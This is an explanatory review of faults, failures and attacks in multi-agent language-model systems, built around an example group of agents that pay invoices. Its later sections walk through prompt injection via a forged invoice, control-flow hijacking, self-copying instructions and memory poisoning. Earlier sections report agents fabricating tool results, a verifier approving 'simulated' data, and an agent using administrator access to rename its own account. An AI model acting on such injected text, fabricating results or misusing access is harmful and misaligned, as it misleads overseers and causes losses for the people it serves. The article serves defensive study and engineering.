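# Security and resilience of multi-agent AI systems: faults, attacks, isolation, redundancy and recovery

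## What are these systems, and what does it mean for one to be dependable?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, each built around a language model, that divide work among themselves. The programs call tools, send one another messages, read and write shared files and hand off tasks. Developers build these systems to write software, research questions on the web and process paperwork. Mistakes and attackers' text can spread between agents through every link they use to cooperate. Engineers have worked on this kind of problem since the 1950s for telephone exchanges, aircraft and banks. Their field is called dependable computing, and much of its vocabulary applies to agents, though it is less clear how many of its methods do.

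### How an agent works

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot open a file or send a payment. An agent is a language model run in a loop by surrounding software, often called the harness. The harness first assembles the text the model will read, called the context, from standing instructions, the task, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. If the model's output contains a tool call (the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a database lookup with an order number), the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

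An agent consists of both a model and a harness, the code that runs around the model, and either can fail. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) scanned the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent. In 26 runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a call and stopped the directing agent. In 25 of those, the script around the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had produced, a fault in the script that a better model would not have fixed.

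The loop also creates many opportunities for error. If a task needs N steps and each is independently correct with probability p, the chance that all are correct is p^N. At p = 0.99, this chance drops below one half at 69 steps. Wang and colleagues offer the formula only as a baseline, because agents sometimes recover from an error and one error can make the next more likely.

### How agents connect

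A multi-agent system consists of two or more separately addressable agents, where the output of one affects another. The simplest link is a message, which the harness delivers by placing one agent's output in another's context. Agents can also share state, meaning memory, files, plans or summaries that more than one of them reads or writes. An agent that writes to shared state may not know who will read the entry or when, so the entry can affect a decision made months later. Delegation passes on a task and often some authority. The orchestrator is the agent or program that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Two agents that never exchange messages can still affect each other through a common tool, as when one changes a database row that the other later looks up.

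Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in late 2024. An MCP server wraps a service such as a calendar or a database, describes each of its tools in ordinary language, and lists the arguments each tool accepts. The harness copies these descriptions into the model's context and forwards the model's calls to the server. A developer can thus write a connector once and use it with many agents, but text written by the server's author then enters the context of every agent connected to that server. Researchers in dependable computing have begun to study the consequences. The *Conference Program* (2026) of the International Conference on Dependable Systems and Networks (DSN), the field's main conference, lists a paper on security problems across MCP servers and another on the abuse of resources through MCP.

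A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. In a chain, each agent passes its result to the next. In a star, every agent exchanges messages only with a hub, usually the orchestrator. In a hierarchy, a top orchestrator directs other orchestrators, which direct agents of their own. In a fully connected group, any agent can message any other. A chain, star or hierarchy of n agents has n − 1 links, while a fully connected group has n(n − 1)/2. For five agents, that is 4 links versus 10. Shared memory adds paths that this count leaves out. If all five agents in a chain read and write the same store, any of them can pass information to any other, as in a fully connected group.

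### A group of agents that pays invoices

Consider a company that receives suppliers' invoices by e-mail and leaves their payment to five agents.

| Agent | Work | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Reads the invoice and extracts the supplier, amount, bank account and order number | Shared memory |
| Records agent | Checks the extracted fields against the purchase order | Shared memory |
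| Reviewer | Reads the fields and the result of the check, then approves or refuses | Approval status |
| Payments agent | Sends approved amounts to the bank | The company's money |
| Orchestrator | Assigns each invoice and passes results on | The tasks of the other four |

Messages pass through the orchestrator, so the group's communication forms a star. Work moves along a chain from intake to payment, and the shared memory connects all the agents. Only the payments agent holds the payment tool, but it pays whatever amount the other agents have prepared, so they can also cause losses.

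### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the standard vocabulary. A system delivers a service to its users, which may be people or other systems, so the reviewer is a user of the records agent. A *failure* is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the judged or hypothesised cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it, and many errors never cause a failure because later data overwrite them or no one uses the wrong value.

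Suppose a German supplier bills the company for forty boxes of paper at €31.25 each. The invoice shows the total of €1,250 in German notation, as 1.250,00. The intake agent's instructions don't cover number formats. This omission is a fault that stayed dormant while the agent processed hundreds of British invoices. The German invoice activates the fault, and the model drops both punctuation marks, producing 125000. The intake agent now contains an error. When it writes €125,000 to the shared memory, the error crosses the boundary at which the agent delivers its service, and the agent has failed. The system as a whole has not failed yet, since no money has moved.

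Next the records agent reads the amount. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, the failure of one component is an external fault for the component that depends on it. An external fault usually does harm only where there is a vulnerability, an internal fault that allows the external one to cause harm. The records agent's vulnerability is that it checks only whether an invoice is below the ceiling of the supplier's annual order, here €200,000, so it reports a match. That wrong report is a failure of the records agent and a fault for the reviewer, which finds a tidy record and a positive check, and approves. The system fails when the payments agent sends €125,000. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, names the steps in this chain: activation leads from fault to error, propagation from error to failure, and causation from that failure to the next fault.

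If the purchase order had been for exactly €1,250, the mismatch would have exposed the misreading and could have stopped the chain early, even though nobody keeps purchase orders for that purpose. Avižienis and colleagues call this unintentional redundancy. The misreading may also cause problems after the payment, because the wrong amount is still in the shared memory as a latent error, present but undetected, and next month's cash forecast may use it.

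The missing instruction, the lax check and the reviewer that never opened the original invoice could each be called the fault. A fault is the "adjudged" cause of an error, and that judgement depends partly on what one is able to repair. The distinction matters in practice with agents, because someone who knows only that a verifier failed does not know what to fix. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs, and in 44 of them a verifier had approved something wrong. The model attributed those 44 to 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 corrupted handoffs, 4 misread observations and 2 defective task descriptions. No human checked the annotations for agreement, so the exact counts are uncertain.

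Components also differ in how they fail. One that halts is fairly easy to handle, because the others can notice that it has stopped responding. The hardest case is a Byzantine fault, in which a component may behave arbitrarily, including sending conflicting information to different peers. An intake agent that reports one amount to the records agent and another to the reviewer has a Byzantine fault, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

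### Attacks as one class of fault

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults by eight two-way distinctions, including whether a fault arises during development or use, inside or outside the system, and with or without malice. An attack, in this scheme, is a malicious external fault. The eight distinctions give 256 combinations, of which they judged 31 likely.

A fraudster might send the company an invoice with small print saying that the supplier's bank account has changed and the records check is already complete. If the intake agent acts on this text, the attack is a prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the data it reads as an instruction. The false account number then passes through the shared memory, the check and the approval, as the misread amount did. A rule that compares every account number with the one on file would stop both this fraud and an honest typing mistake,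 which is the best argument for treating accidents and attacks together.

The argument is weaker when someone needs to estimate a failure rate. A company can count how often its agents misread amounts and expect a similar rate next month, but past counts are a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker looks for the one wording that works and then repeats it. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledged in 2004 that there was no accepted basis in probability for evaluating security against intentional faults.

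### What dependability requires

Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". Their second definition, which is easier to apply, is that a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than its users can accept. For example, the company might tolerate one late payment in a hundred but no payments to strangers.

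Dependability has several attributes. For the invoice group, *availability* means that it is ready to process an invoice when one arrives, and *reliability* means that it keeps processing invoices correctly. *Safety* is the absence of catastrophic consequences, such as an emptied account. *Integrity* is the absence of improper alterations, such as changes to stored bank details, and *maintainability* is the ease with which staff can repair or change the system. Security combines availability for authorised actions, integrity against unauthorised alterations, and *confidentiality*, the absence of unauthorised disclosure. These attributes can conflict. For example, freezing every payment at the slightest doubt makes the group safer but less available.

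Engineers pursue these attributes by four means. Fault *prevention* keeps faults out of the system, for example by giving the intake agent a fixed number format. Fault *tolerance* avoids failure when faults are present, either by detecting errors and recovering from them or by masking them. The classic example of masking is triple modular redundancy (TMR), in which three components do the same job and a voter takes the majority answer. Fault *removal* finds and corrects faults through testing, including fault injection, in which testers deliberately introduce faults to see how the system responds. Fault *forecasting* estimates how many faults remain and what they are likely to do. Designers also try to build fault containment regions, which are parts whose internal faults cannot corrupt anything outside them.

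No tolerance mechanism works every time. A mechanism's *coverage* is the probability that it works, given that the fault or error it should handle has occurred. Coverage is lower when the designer's assumptions about faults are wrong. On the German invoice, for example, forty boxes at €31.25 make €1,250, so checking quantity times price against the total should catch the €125,000. But a model that drops the comma in the total may well drop it in the unit price too, and the check then passes because forty times 3125 is 125,000. This is a common-cause failure, in which several values or components go wrong for the same reason, such as a shared model or a poisoned document they all depend on.

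*Resilience* is the persistence of dependability when faults, attacks or changes occur. In the 2004 taxonomy, the word was a synonym for fault tolerance. Laprie later defined it as a separate concept, with ubiquitous computing systems in mind.

### What language models change

An agent given the same invoice twice may read it differently each time. Ceccarelli's *Perspectives on the future of dependable systems* (2026) notes a suggestion that engineers treat AI models as stochastic processes, and a related proposal to evaluate them for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety as well as accuracy. Older software can also behave inconsistently. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish solid faults, which engineers can reproduce at will, from elusive ones, which appear only under rare combinations of conditions, and note that rolling back and retrying often works against elusive faults.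 An agent that retries a payment, however, could pay the supplier twice. Conventional payment software attaches a key to each request so that the bank can discard duplicates. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model generates the request afresh on each attempt, so the retry may differ in content and may not match a key derived from the first request.

The specification also changes, because much of what tells an agent its job is prose, such as "approve invoices that match the order". That instruction leaves unclear whether an invoice for 39 boxes matches an order for 40. Avižienis and colleagues define failure by what the system is for, not by its written description, so a service can comply with its specification and still fail, which reveals a fault in the specification. Prose leaves more room for such faults than a formal specification does, and agents can fill the gaps in odd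 ways. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent, logged in as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

No alarm sounded during those 81 turns, and this may be the most important change. Conventional software often stops with an error message when it cannot process something, but a language model produces a wrong amount as fluently as a right one. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Obada Kraishan in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. Ordinary integrity checks do not help much here because they confirm only that a stored item is intact, and the entry "€125,000" can be intact and still be wrong.

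The 2004 taxonomy already names these problems as elusive faults, specification faults, and unsignalled failures, in which the system gives its user no warning. The remedies assume, for example, that components fail independently and that a failed component can be recognised. Such assumptions are harder to rely on when the components are agents.

### What the dependability community proposes

Working Group 10.4 of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), the group for dependable computing and fault tolerance, met in Kaunas, Lithuania, from 4 to 7 May 2026. In its summary, *The Past Shapes the Future* (2026), the group called AI the central challenge for its field and judged that avoiding agentic systems carried more risk than engaging with them. It also argued that the failure modes of language models and agents fall outside the scope of traditional dependability frameworks.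 Its reasons included random behaviour, sensitivity to inputs unlike the training data, loops that can make results worse with each pass, and sequences of tool calls that are harmless individually but can cause harm together.

The group nonetheless recommended adapting the established principles rather than abandoning them. It named fault tolerance, redundancy, formal specification and assurance arguments (structured cases, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for use). For aviation, cars and infrastructure, it asked for independent assessment, validation in stages, and assurance in proportion to the consequences of failure. It also wanted understandability to become a research goal in its own right, and preferred designs that people can take apart and audit over single end-to-end systems, even where the end-to-end systems perform better in the short term.

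This is expert judgement and should be weighed as such. The IFIP WG 10.4 (2026) summary reports 23 participants, 19 from Europe and 4 from North America, and no experiment in which an adapted method succeeded on agents. The group also has a stake in whether its own methods remain useful, but its members have long experience of methods that failed once their assumptions no longer held.

A month later, the first International Workshop on Composable Resilience for Agentic AI focused on modular designs. In its announcement, DSN's *CRAI 2026* (2026), Eman Hammad and Jaewon Kim of Texas A&M University described "monolithic brittleness", in which a single failure has unpredictable consequences across the whole system. They aimed to break agents' workflows into modules that engineers can analyse, with explicit interfaces, fault boundaries and verifiable properties. The preliminary programme for 22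 June includes papers on turning agents' failure paths into estimates of residual risk, on the gap between what an architecture can do and what can be assured about the whole system, and on defences against malicious add-on skills for agents. Hammad later told TAMIDS (2026), the Texas A&M Institute of Data Science, that the workshop had brought academia and industry together to discuss designing resilience into systems.

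For the invoice group, the workshop's plan would start at the handover between intake and records. The interface could require a decimal amount, a currency code and a copy of the original characters from the page. A short conventional program could then parse those characters using the number format of the supplier's country and reject any amount that disagreed, which would have caught the incorrect €125,000. The handover from the records agent to the reviewer is harder to check because it consists of a sentence, "the invoice matches the order", and no parser can tell from it which comparison the agent made.

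## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

No attacker caused the misreading of the German invoice. Accidents like it differ mainly in whether anyone can tell they have happened. In a *crash fault*, a component stops, times out or returns an error message, so the components that depend on it have a signal to react to. A payments agent that cannot reach the bank has a crash fault. In a *silent semantic fault*, a component delivers well-formed output on time, but the output is wrong, as when an intake agent writes €125,000 for €1,250.

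Small errors are common even in runs that end well. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, collected 1,828 traces (complete logs of a run) from nine pairings of a multi-agent system with a benchmark. They had a language model mark every local error that did not by itself decide the outcome. At least one such error appeared in 54.3% of the successful traces and 75.2% of the failed ones. Failed tool calls, the errors most likely to produce an error message, made up only about a quarter of these errors. Two people checked 45 of the traces. Both confirmed 64 of the 73 errors the model had marked, and between them they found 21 it had missed, so the counts are probably somewhat low.

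### In an agent's reasoning

Suppose a supplier sends a credit note for €600, which confirms that the supplier owes the company money. The intake agent has the full text in its context but records the note as an invoice, so the company pays €600 that it should have received.

Wang and colleagues traced each of their 95 failed runs back to the earliest fault that led to the failure. In 40 runs, that fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information, as with the credit note. In 25, an agent fabricated something, such as the result of a lookup it never performed, and in 10, an agent misread or dropped an observation.

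These faults tend to enter early. In the 88 runs that came from Who&When, a public collection of failed agent runs, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Human annotators had already marked a "decisive" step in each of these runs, but Wang and colleagues placed the origin earlier in 37 of them, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption before that step. A reviewer at the end of the chain is therefore often many steps away from the fault it needs to find.

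### In a tool call

An agent can also fail by not acting. The records agent might write "the purchase order is for €1,250" without querying the order database.

In *When Agents Fail to Act*, Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026) studied such failures on a task similar to the invoice group's. One agent read e-mailed documents with a tool that turns images into text, another queried and updated a database, and a third coordinated the work and decided whether each invoice reconciled. They ran 1,980 synthetic test cases, half of them with images, and sorted the errors into 12 categories, with four ways to fail for each of three tools.

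Success depended heavily on the model. Among the open Qwen2.5 models, it rose from 13.9% with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 57.3% with 7 billion, 96.6% with 14 billion and 100% with 32 billion. Size wasn't the only factor, since the 72-billion version scored 95.1% and Functionary, a 70-billion model from another family, scored only 53.2%. The required format matters too. *MASLab (2025)*, which compares many multi-agent methods in one codebase, used a 14-billion Qwen2.5 model to run a method that first recruits a set number of agents in a fixed format. Format errors caused 57% of that method's failures on a mathematics benchmark.

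In the invoice study, most failures occurred before the tool ran. Huang, Malwe and Wang read 200 of these cases from three of the weaker models. In about 68%, the agent answered in prose without calling the tool. In the other 32% or so, it made a malformed call, with a wrong tool name, broken syntax or an invented parameter. A harness can reject a malformed call and prompt the model to retry. An omitted call is harder to notice because the agent's only output is a confident statement about the order.

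The software around the model also causes many failures. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) gathered 13,602 bug reports and fixes from 40 open-source agent projects. They analysed a random sample of 385 by hand and derived 34 types of fault. The most frequent root cause, at 28%, was a mismatch between the data one component produced and the data the next one required. Changes in outside libraries came second, at 22%. A smaller group of cases involved changes to the model provider's interface. For example, an update to OpenAI's client software removed a time-limit setting, and requests from AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents, began to fail.

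The same kind of change could affect the invoice group in two ways. If the bank renamed the "amount" field of its payment tool, every payment would immediately fail, and someone would fix the connector that morning. If the bank kept the name but started reading the number as cents, a payment of €1,250 would go out as €12.50 and the tool would report success.

### In a message between agents

Messages can lose content in transit. Suppose an invoice has a second page that deducts €200 for damaged boxes, but the reviewer receives only the first page. That page is readable and includes a supplier, a total and an order number, and nothing on it suggests that another page is missing.

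In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created such faults deliberately. They gave small teams of agents 100 tasks in online shopping, website administration, forum use, software repair and office work. In each team, a worker gathered evidence, and others verified it and made decisions based on it. In each faulted run, the researchers dropped, delayed, truncated, altered or replaced a message. The fault took effect in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of those failed. Because the faults were deliberate, this figure doesn't show how often messages go wrong in ordinary use.

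The logs for 8,335 of the failures were complete enough to show whether anything signalled a problem when the fault occurred. In 20.7% of these, nothing did, and the share varied widely by type of fault.

| What happened to the message | Share of the resulting failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence was missing | 76.2% |
| The content was altered | 26.3% |
| An old message arrived in place of the new one | 10.0% |
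| A request for work never arrived | 2.3% |
| The evidence never arrived | 0% |
| The message missed its deadline | 0% |

In one forum task, three required fields were lost from the evidence, and the verifier accepted the incomplete evidence. The team's final answer was correct, but Zhou and colleagues counted the run as a failure because the delivered evidence did not support the answer. Some users would have called it a success, so the 76.2% depends partly on this strict scoring. Strict scoring does suit payments, because an auditor may later ask why the money left the account.

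The most harmful fault also depends on the task. In teams where the worker's evidence also went directly to the final decision-maker, altered content caused 99.6% of shopping tasks to fail but only 3.1% of software repairs. Missing content caused 53.0% of the shopping tasks and all of the software repairs to fail. Switching between the three models in the study recovered at most 4.5% of failures, while rearranging the agents recovered 19.3% to 27.0%. The choice of model mattered a great deal for tool calls because better models make fewer malformed calls, but even a better model cannot read content it never received.

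### In shared state

Two invoices for €800 arrive on the same morning, both against an order with €1,000 left to spend. The records agent handles them in parallel. Each run reads the €1,000 balance from shared memory, finds that €800 fits, and reports a match. The company overspends by €600, although neither run made a mistake on its own.

Databases prevent such conflicts with transactions, which make one update wait for another or start again. An agent makes the conflicts harder to prevent because it copies the balance into its context and may act on that copy several steps later, when the database no longer protects it.

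There is little evidence on how often this happens. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies (2026)* reports finding no cases of one type of conflict over shared data in 600 public traces of multi-agent runs, which puts the rate below 0.61% with 95% confidence. But those traces record conversations and tool calls, with little of the concurrent work on shared data that would cause the conflict, so the result is weak evidence that deployed systems are safe from it.

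Shah and colleagues traced 14% of their cases to difficulty managing state, although only three cases showed up as concurrency errors. In Letta, a framework for agents with long-term memory, different steps built the agent's state record with different fields, and later steps crashed when fields they needed were missing. A bug in another project, CAMEL, gave memory entries wrong timestamps. In the invoice group, the same bug could make a supplier's old bank account look newer than its current one without causing a crash.

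### In dividing and checking the work

An orchestrator needs to check whether an invoice matches its purchase order, but it shortens the request to "confirm that this invoice has a purchase order". The records agent checks only that a purchase order exists and answers "confirmed". The reviewer then treats that answer as confirmation that the amounts agree.

Wang and colleagues found this pattern in CaptainAgent, a system in which a manager assembles a team of experts for each question. In 10 of 59 failed runs, the manager gave its team a garbled task or a different one, so the agents that did the work never received the real question.

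The best-known classification of coordination failures is MAST, from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They analysed 150 traces closely and defined 14 failure modes in three groups. System-design failures include ignoring the task specification and repeating steps. Inter-agent misalignment includes withholding information and disregarding what another agent has said. Task-verification failures are stopping too early, checking incompletely and checking incorrectly. The team then used a language model to help apply these labels to more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks.

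*Ask Your Advisor (2026)* applies the same labels to newer runs in which an agent could consult a stronger model. The most common errors were ignored input and incorrect verification. In software repair, agents often disregarded the advice if they didn't decide for themselves when to receive it. Some failures can occur only when agents communicate, so a team that communicates more may show more coordination failures without being worse at the task.

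Checking often fails because each agent relies on an earlier one to have done the substantive work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* describes a pipeline of forecasting agents that produced a confident probability even though the later agents never checked whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance.

### Why a plausible wrong value is harder to handle than a crash

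A harness can handle a crash without understanding the task. If no reply arrives within thirty seconds, it can try again, call a spare agent or stop. But an agent can recognise a wrong invoice amount, such as €125,000, only if it knows what the invoice was for or at least checks the invoice again.

Agents seldom correct one another's errors. Of the 3,044 local errors that Huang, Narechania and Sinha classified, the agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in 14.3%. An orchestrator intervened in 9.8%, and a fellow agent repaired the error in only 1.4%. Another 17.6% spread without correction, and most of the rest had little effect or had outcomes that the classification did not distinguish.

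The reviewer misses the error partly because it never opens the original invoice, and the two documents it does read both contain €125,000. A second reviewer with the same two documents would also approve, relying on the same misreading.

But agents often fail to correct an error even when they have access to evidence of it. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

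In 29 runs, an agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation, but none of the responses fully removed the wrong information. A typical response was a new plan that changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the loop returned in another form.

These figures probably make agents look worse than they are, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs. Their sample excludes any run that an agent saved by using the contradicting evidence. Huang, Narechania and Sinha counted self-corrections, which show that agents do recover from some errors, so the 88% of cases in which agents ignored the evidence should not be generalized to all runs.

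Huang, Narechania and Sinha tested whether correcting a small error would have changed the outcome. They returned runs to the moment of a marked error, replaced the faulty step with a correction and let the agents continue. As a control, they replayed the same runs with the faulty step left in. For MetaGPT, a simulated software company that here answered multiple-choice questions, correction raised the share of failed runs that then succeeded from 1.0% to 47.2%. Three other pairings also improved clearly. For two systems that do long web research, any effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The corrections came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have been more capable than the agents it helped, so some of the gain could reflect its knowledge of the answers.

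Wang and colleagues also judged which controls could have observed each error and reached the affected state. An independent judge that reads the evidence the worker did not use would have reached 74% of the failures. In the invoice group, this would be a reviewer that opens the original document. Task terms fixed at the start, such as a written rule that the amounts must match, would have reached 67%. Checking beliefs against the outside world before acting on them, such as by querying the order database again before payment, would have reached 43%. Restoring an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, which the restored agent would have followed again. These are judgements from logs, and nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place.

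### What the taxonomies agree on, and where they may mislead

The studies mostly find trouble where one component's output becomes another's input. The bug reports show data arriving in an unexpected format, and the traces show one agent acting on a mistaken belief passed on by another. The studies also find that checking is weak, but they differ on which faults are most common. Shah and colleagues' printed categories add up to 370 faults, of which 155 are in infrastructure, while 71 of Wang and colleagues' 95 failures began in an agent's plans, facts and beliefs.

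Much of this disagreement comes from whether the material studied is conversation traces or bug reports. If a library conflict prevents a system from starting, there is no conversation to analyse. A plausible wrong answer leads to a bug report only if someone notices it.

| Study | Material | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Over 1,600 traces from seven frameworks | Conflicts over shared data |
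| Shah and colleagues | 385 bug reports and fixes | Wrong outputs that nobody noticed |
| Huang, Malwe and Wang | 1,980 synthetic invoice cases | Faults unrelated to the three tools |
| Zhou and colleagues | 15,882 runs with an injected message fault | Errors in a model's own reasoning |
| Wang and colleagues | 95 failed runs | Errors that agents corrected in time |

Developers pointed out some of the same gaps. Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 practitioners, and 122 said the taxonomy broadly reflected their experience. But several wanted more on coordination between agents, and one wanted a separate category for output that looks correct but is logically wrong.

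Agreement between the trace studies is weaker support than it seems, because they reuse one another's data. Huang, Narechania and Sinha took 1,048 of their 1,828 traces from Cemri and colleagues' collection, and Wang and colleagues also took a few runs from it. The collection is also less "multi-agent" than its name implies. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield (2026)*, whose analysis required counting handoffs between agents, excludes 627 of the collection's 1,642 traces. Of these, 597 come from the AG2 framework and have logs that almost never show a change of speaker, and the other 30 come from a system with a single agent.

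The labels also have limits. MAST's "incorrect verification" describes what went wrong at the end, and Wang and colleagues found that each common MAST label covered between 4 and 11 different combinations of where and when the fault began. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* points out that people can reasonably disagree about which step caused a failure because they have different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. *MAESTRO (2026)* reports that language models acting as judges also disagree, even when given the same answers and the same definition of failure.

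This evidence is also dated. Most of the traces in Huang, Narechania and Sinha's collection come from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the invoice experiment used models of the same generation. Much stronger models are now in use. Malformed and omitted calls had almost disappeared in the best models of that generation, so they are probably a small part of what goes wrong in a well-funded deployment today, though they may still matter for a company that runs a small model on its own hardware. There is less reason to think silent message faults have disappeared. Zhou and colleagues still found them with three models from 2026, although none was a leading proprietary system. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems (2025)* notes that a group can fail in ways its members do not, so testing newer models one at a time would not settle the question.

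The consequences in these studies are also milder than in real work. In 92 of Wang and colleagues' runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so a mistake could only lead to a wrong answer. A company can't learn its own rate of silent faults from these studies or from its error logs, which record only the faults that produced a signal. It could instead have a clerk compare a random sample of invoice payments with the original documents each month.

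## How does an attack on one agent reach the others?

The misread €125,000 reached the bank because each agent relied on the one before it. An attacker can exploit the same reliance, and so may need to deceive only the first agent.

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on attacks that spread from one agent to others. It describes an attack by where the attacker starts, which links between agents it crosses, and what fails in the system as a result.

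An attacker can start from any of four positions. An *external* attacker controls only content or services outside the system, like a fraudster who e-mails an invoice. A *user-level* attacker can legitimately give the system work, like an employee who submits expenses. A *member* attacker controls one or more of the agents, and an *infrastructure* attacker controls something the agents share, such as the orchestrator, the memory store or the software that routes messages. Position alone doesn't determine how dangerous an attacker is, because two attackers who each control one agent may differ in which messages they can alter and how long they can stay in the system.

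### One hostile invoice, step by step

Suppose the fraudster's invoice, with its small print about a new bank account and a completed records check, also copies a real supplier's name and order number. Before reaching the bank, the invoice can cross all six interfaces that Yang and colleagues define.

1. *Admission* is the point where content, users or new agents enter the system. The mailbox accepts the e-mail, as it must if new suppliers are to send invoices.
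2. *Message transfer* moves information between agents. The intake agent reports the new account to the orchestrator and adds that the records check is complete. A stranger wrote those words, but the orchestrator receives them from its own intake agent.
3. *State propagation* happens when an agent writes something down that affects a later step. The intake agent saves the new account number in shared memory, next to details that the company's staff entered.
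4. *Collective commitment* turns separate outputs into one decision. The reviewer sees an extracted invoice and what looks like a positive check, and approves. The approval should rest on two sources, but both statements came from the fraudster's page.
5. *Authority transfer and action* is the use of a tool, credential or budget on the strength of what came before. The payments agent receives an approved amount and sends it.
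6. *Detection and intervention* covers monitoring, blocking and undoing. A monitor that reads one message at a time finds a permitted request from a permitted sender at every step.

Researchers call this control-flow hijacking, because the attacker's text determines which agent does what. Each handoff is valid for the two agents involved, but the origin of the request is lost after the first handoff. The payments agent is authorized to pay what the reviewer approves, but nobody authorized an outsider to order a payment. An investigator can see this only by tracing both the origin and the authority through the whole run.

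Yang and colleagues trace the same route in CFH-Hard, a set of test cases for this attack. Outside content enters the system, and trusted agents relay it until it reaches an agent that can run code or send e-mail. If the orchestrator revises its plan during this process, the attacker's text can become part of the plan and affect much later steps. Similar attacks work on teams of agents that write software, in which each agent takes its instructions from a document the previous agent wrote.

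An attacker can also target the messages passing between agents. In several of the reviewed studies, researchers intercepted or rewrote these messages without tampering with the agents' models. In the invoice group, an infrastructure attacker would need control of the routing software to change the account number between the reviewer and the payments agent.

### What can fail at the end

The same route can lead to different kinds of harm. Yang and colleagues sort these harms into seven overlapping categories, and one attack can cause several.

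| What fails | Meaning | Example in the invoice group |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | The attacker's influence escapes the agent it entered | The false account stays in shared memory after staff delete the e-mail |
| Independence | Agents that should provide separate evidence do not | The records agent and the reviewer rely on the same forged page |
| Collective decision | An attacker changes a vote, approval or consensus | A hostile agent talks the reviewer into approving |
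| Goal or trajectory | Interaction steers the system away from its authorised aim | The agents come to put fast payment ahead of checking |
| Confidentiality | Protected information reaches someone without a right to it | A supplier learns a competitor's prices |
| Authorisation | Instructions or authority take effect outside their original purpose | A stranger's e-mail causes a bank transfer |
| Availability | Trouble on one path denies shared resources to the rest | Junk invoices use up the budget for model calls, and nobody gets paid |

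One of these failures can lead to another. A false account number that stays in memory can later be used as evidence for an approval, which then gives the number authority. However, Yang and colleagues assembled this kind of chain from separate papers, and no single study shows an attack completing the whole chain.

### Instructions that copy themselves

The instruction in the fraudster's small print works once, through one agent. A self-copying instruction also includes a request that the agent repeat the whole text in its next output. The next agent reads the text, repeats it, and becomes another source.

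Two attacks from 2024 made this idea well known. Prompt Infection spread from one language model to another as text. Agent Smith used an image to attack agents that can read images, and the paper's title claims that one image can jailbreak a million agents (get them past their safety training) "exponentially fast". The claim depends on every infected agent infecting others. If the number of infected agents doubled each round, one would become more than a million after 20 rounds, though real growth slows as fewer uninfected agents remain.

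The 2024 results come from an earlier generation of models and shouldn't be used as estimates for a system built today. Later studies looked more closely at the surrounding system. Yang and colleagues cite work showing that the topology affects how far a copied instruction spreads and that shared state affects how long it lasts. AgentWorm, from 2026, extends the attack across messages, stored state and agents' actions. Another 2026 study, *When Child Inherits*, considers systems in which agents start other agents. The new agents can inherit a compromised parent's memory and permissions, so removing the first infected agent wouldn't be enough.

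The invoice group's structured fields happen to give it some protection. An amount field has no room for a paragraph of instructions, so an attacker's instructions would have to travel in a free-text note. If the intake agent is allowed to add such notes, the orchestrator will read them and may pass them on to all the other agents.

A contagious instruction can do damage without stealing anything. Contagious recursive blocking attacks (CORBA) spread from agent to agent and stop them from doing useful work. In the invoice group, a blocked records agent could pass the blocking message back to the orchestrator. Every task goes through the orchestrator, so payments would stop. The company might at first mistake this for an ordinary outage.

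### Poisoned memory

When agents have memory, an attack can cause harm long after it arrives. The fraudster's invoice may fail this month because the amount exceeds the order. But if the intake agent has already saved the new account number, a genuine invoice from the real supplier can trigger a payment to the fraudster's account next month. A scan of the e-mail received on the day of the payment would find nothing hostile.

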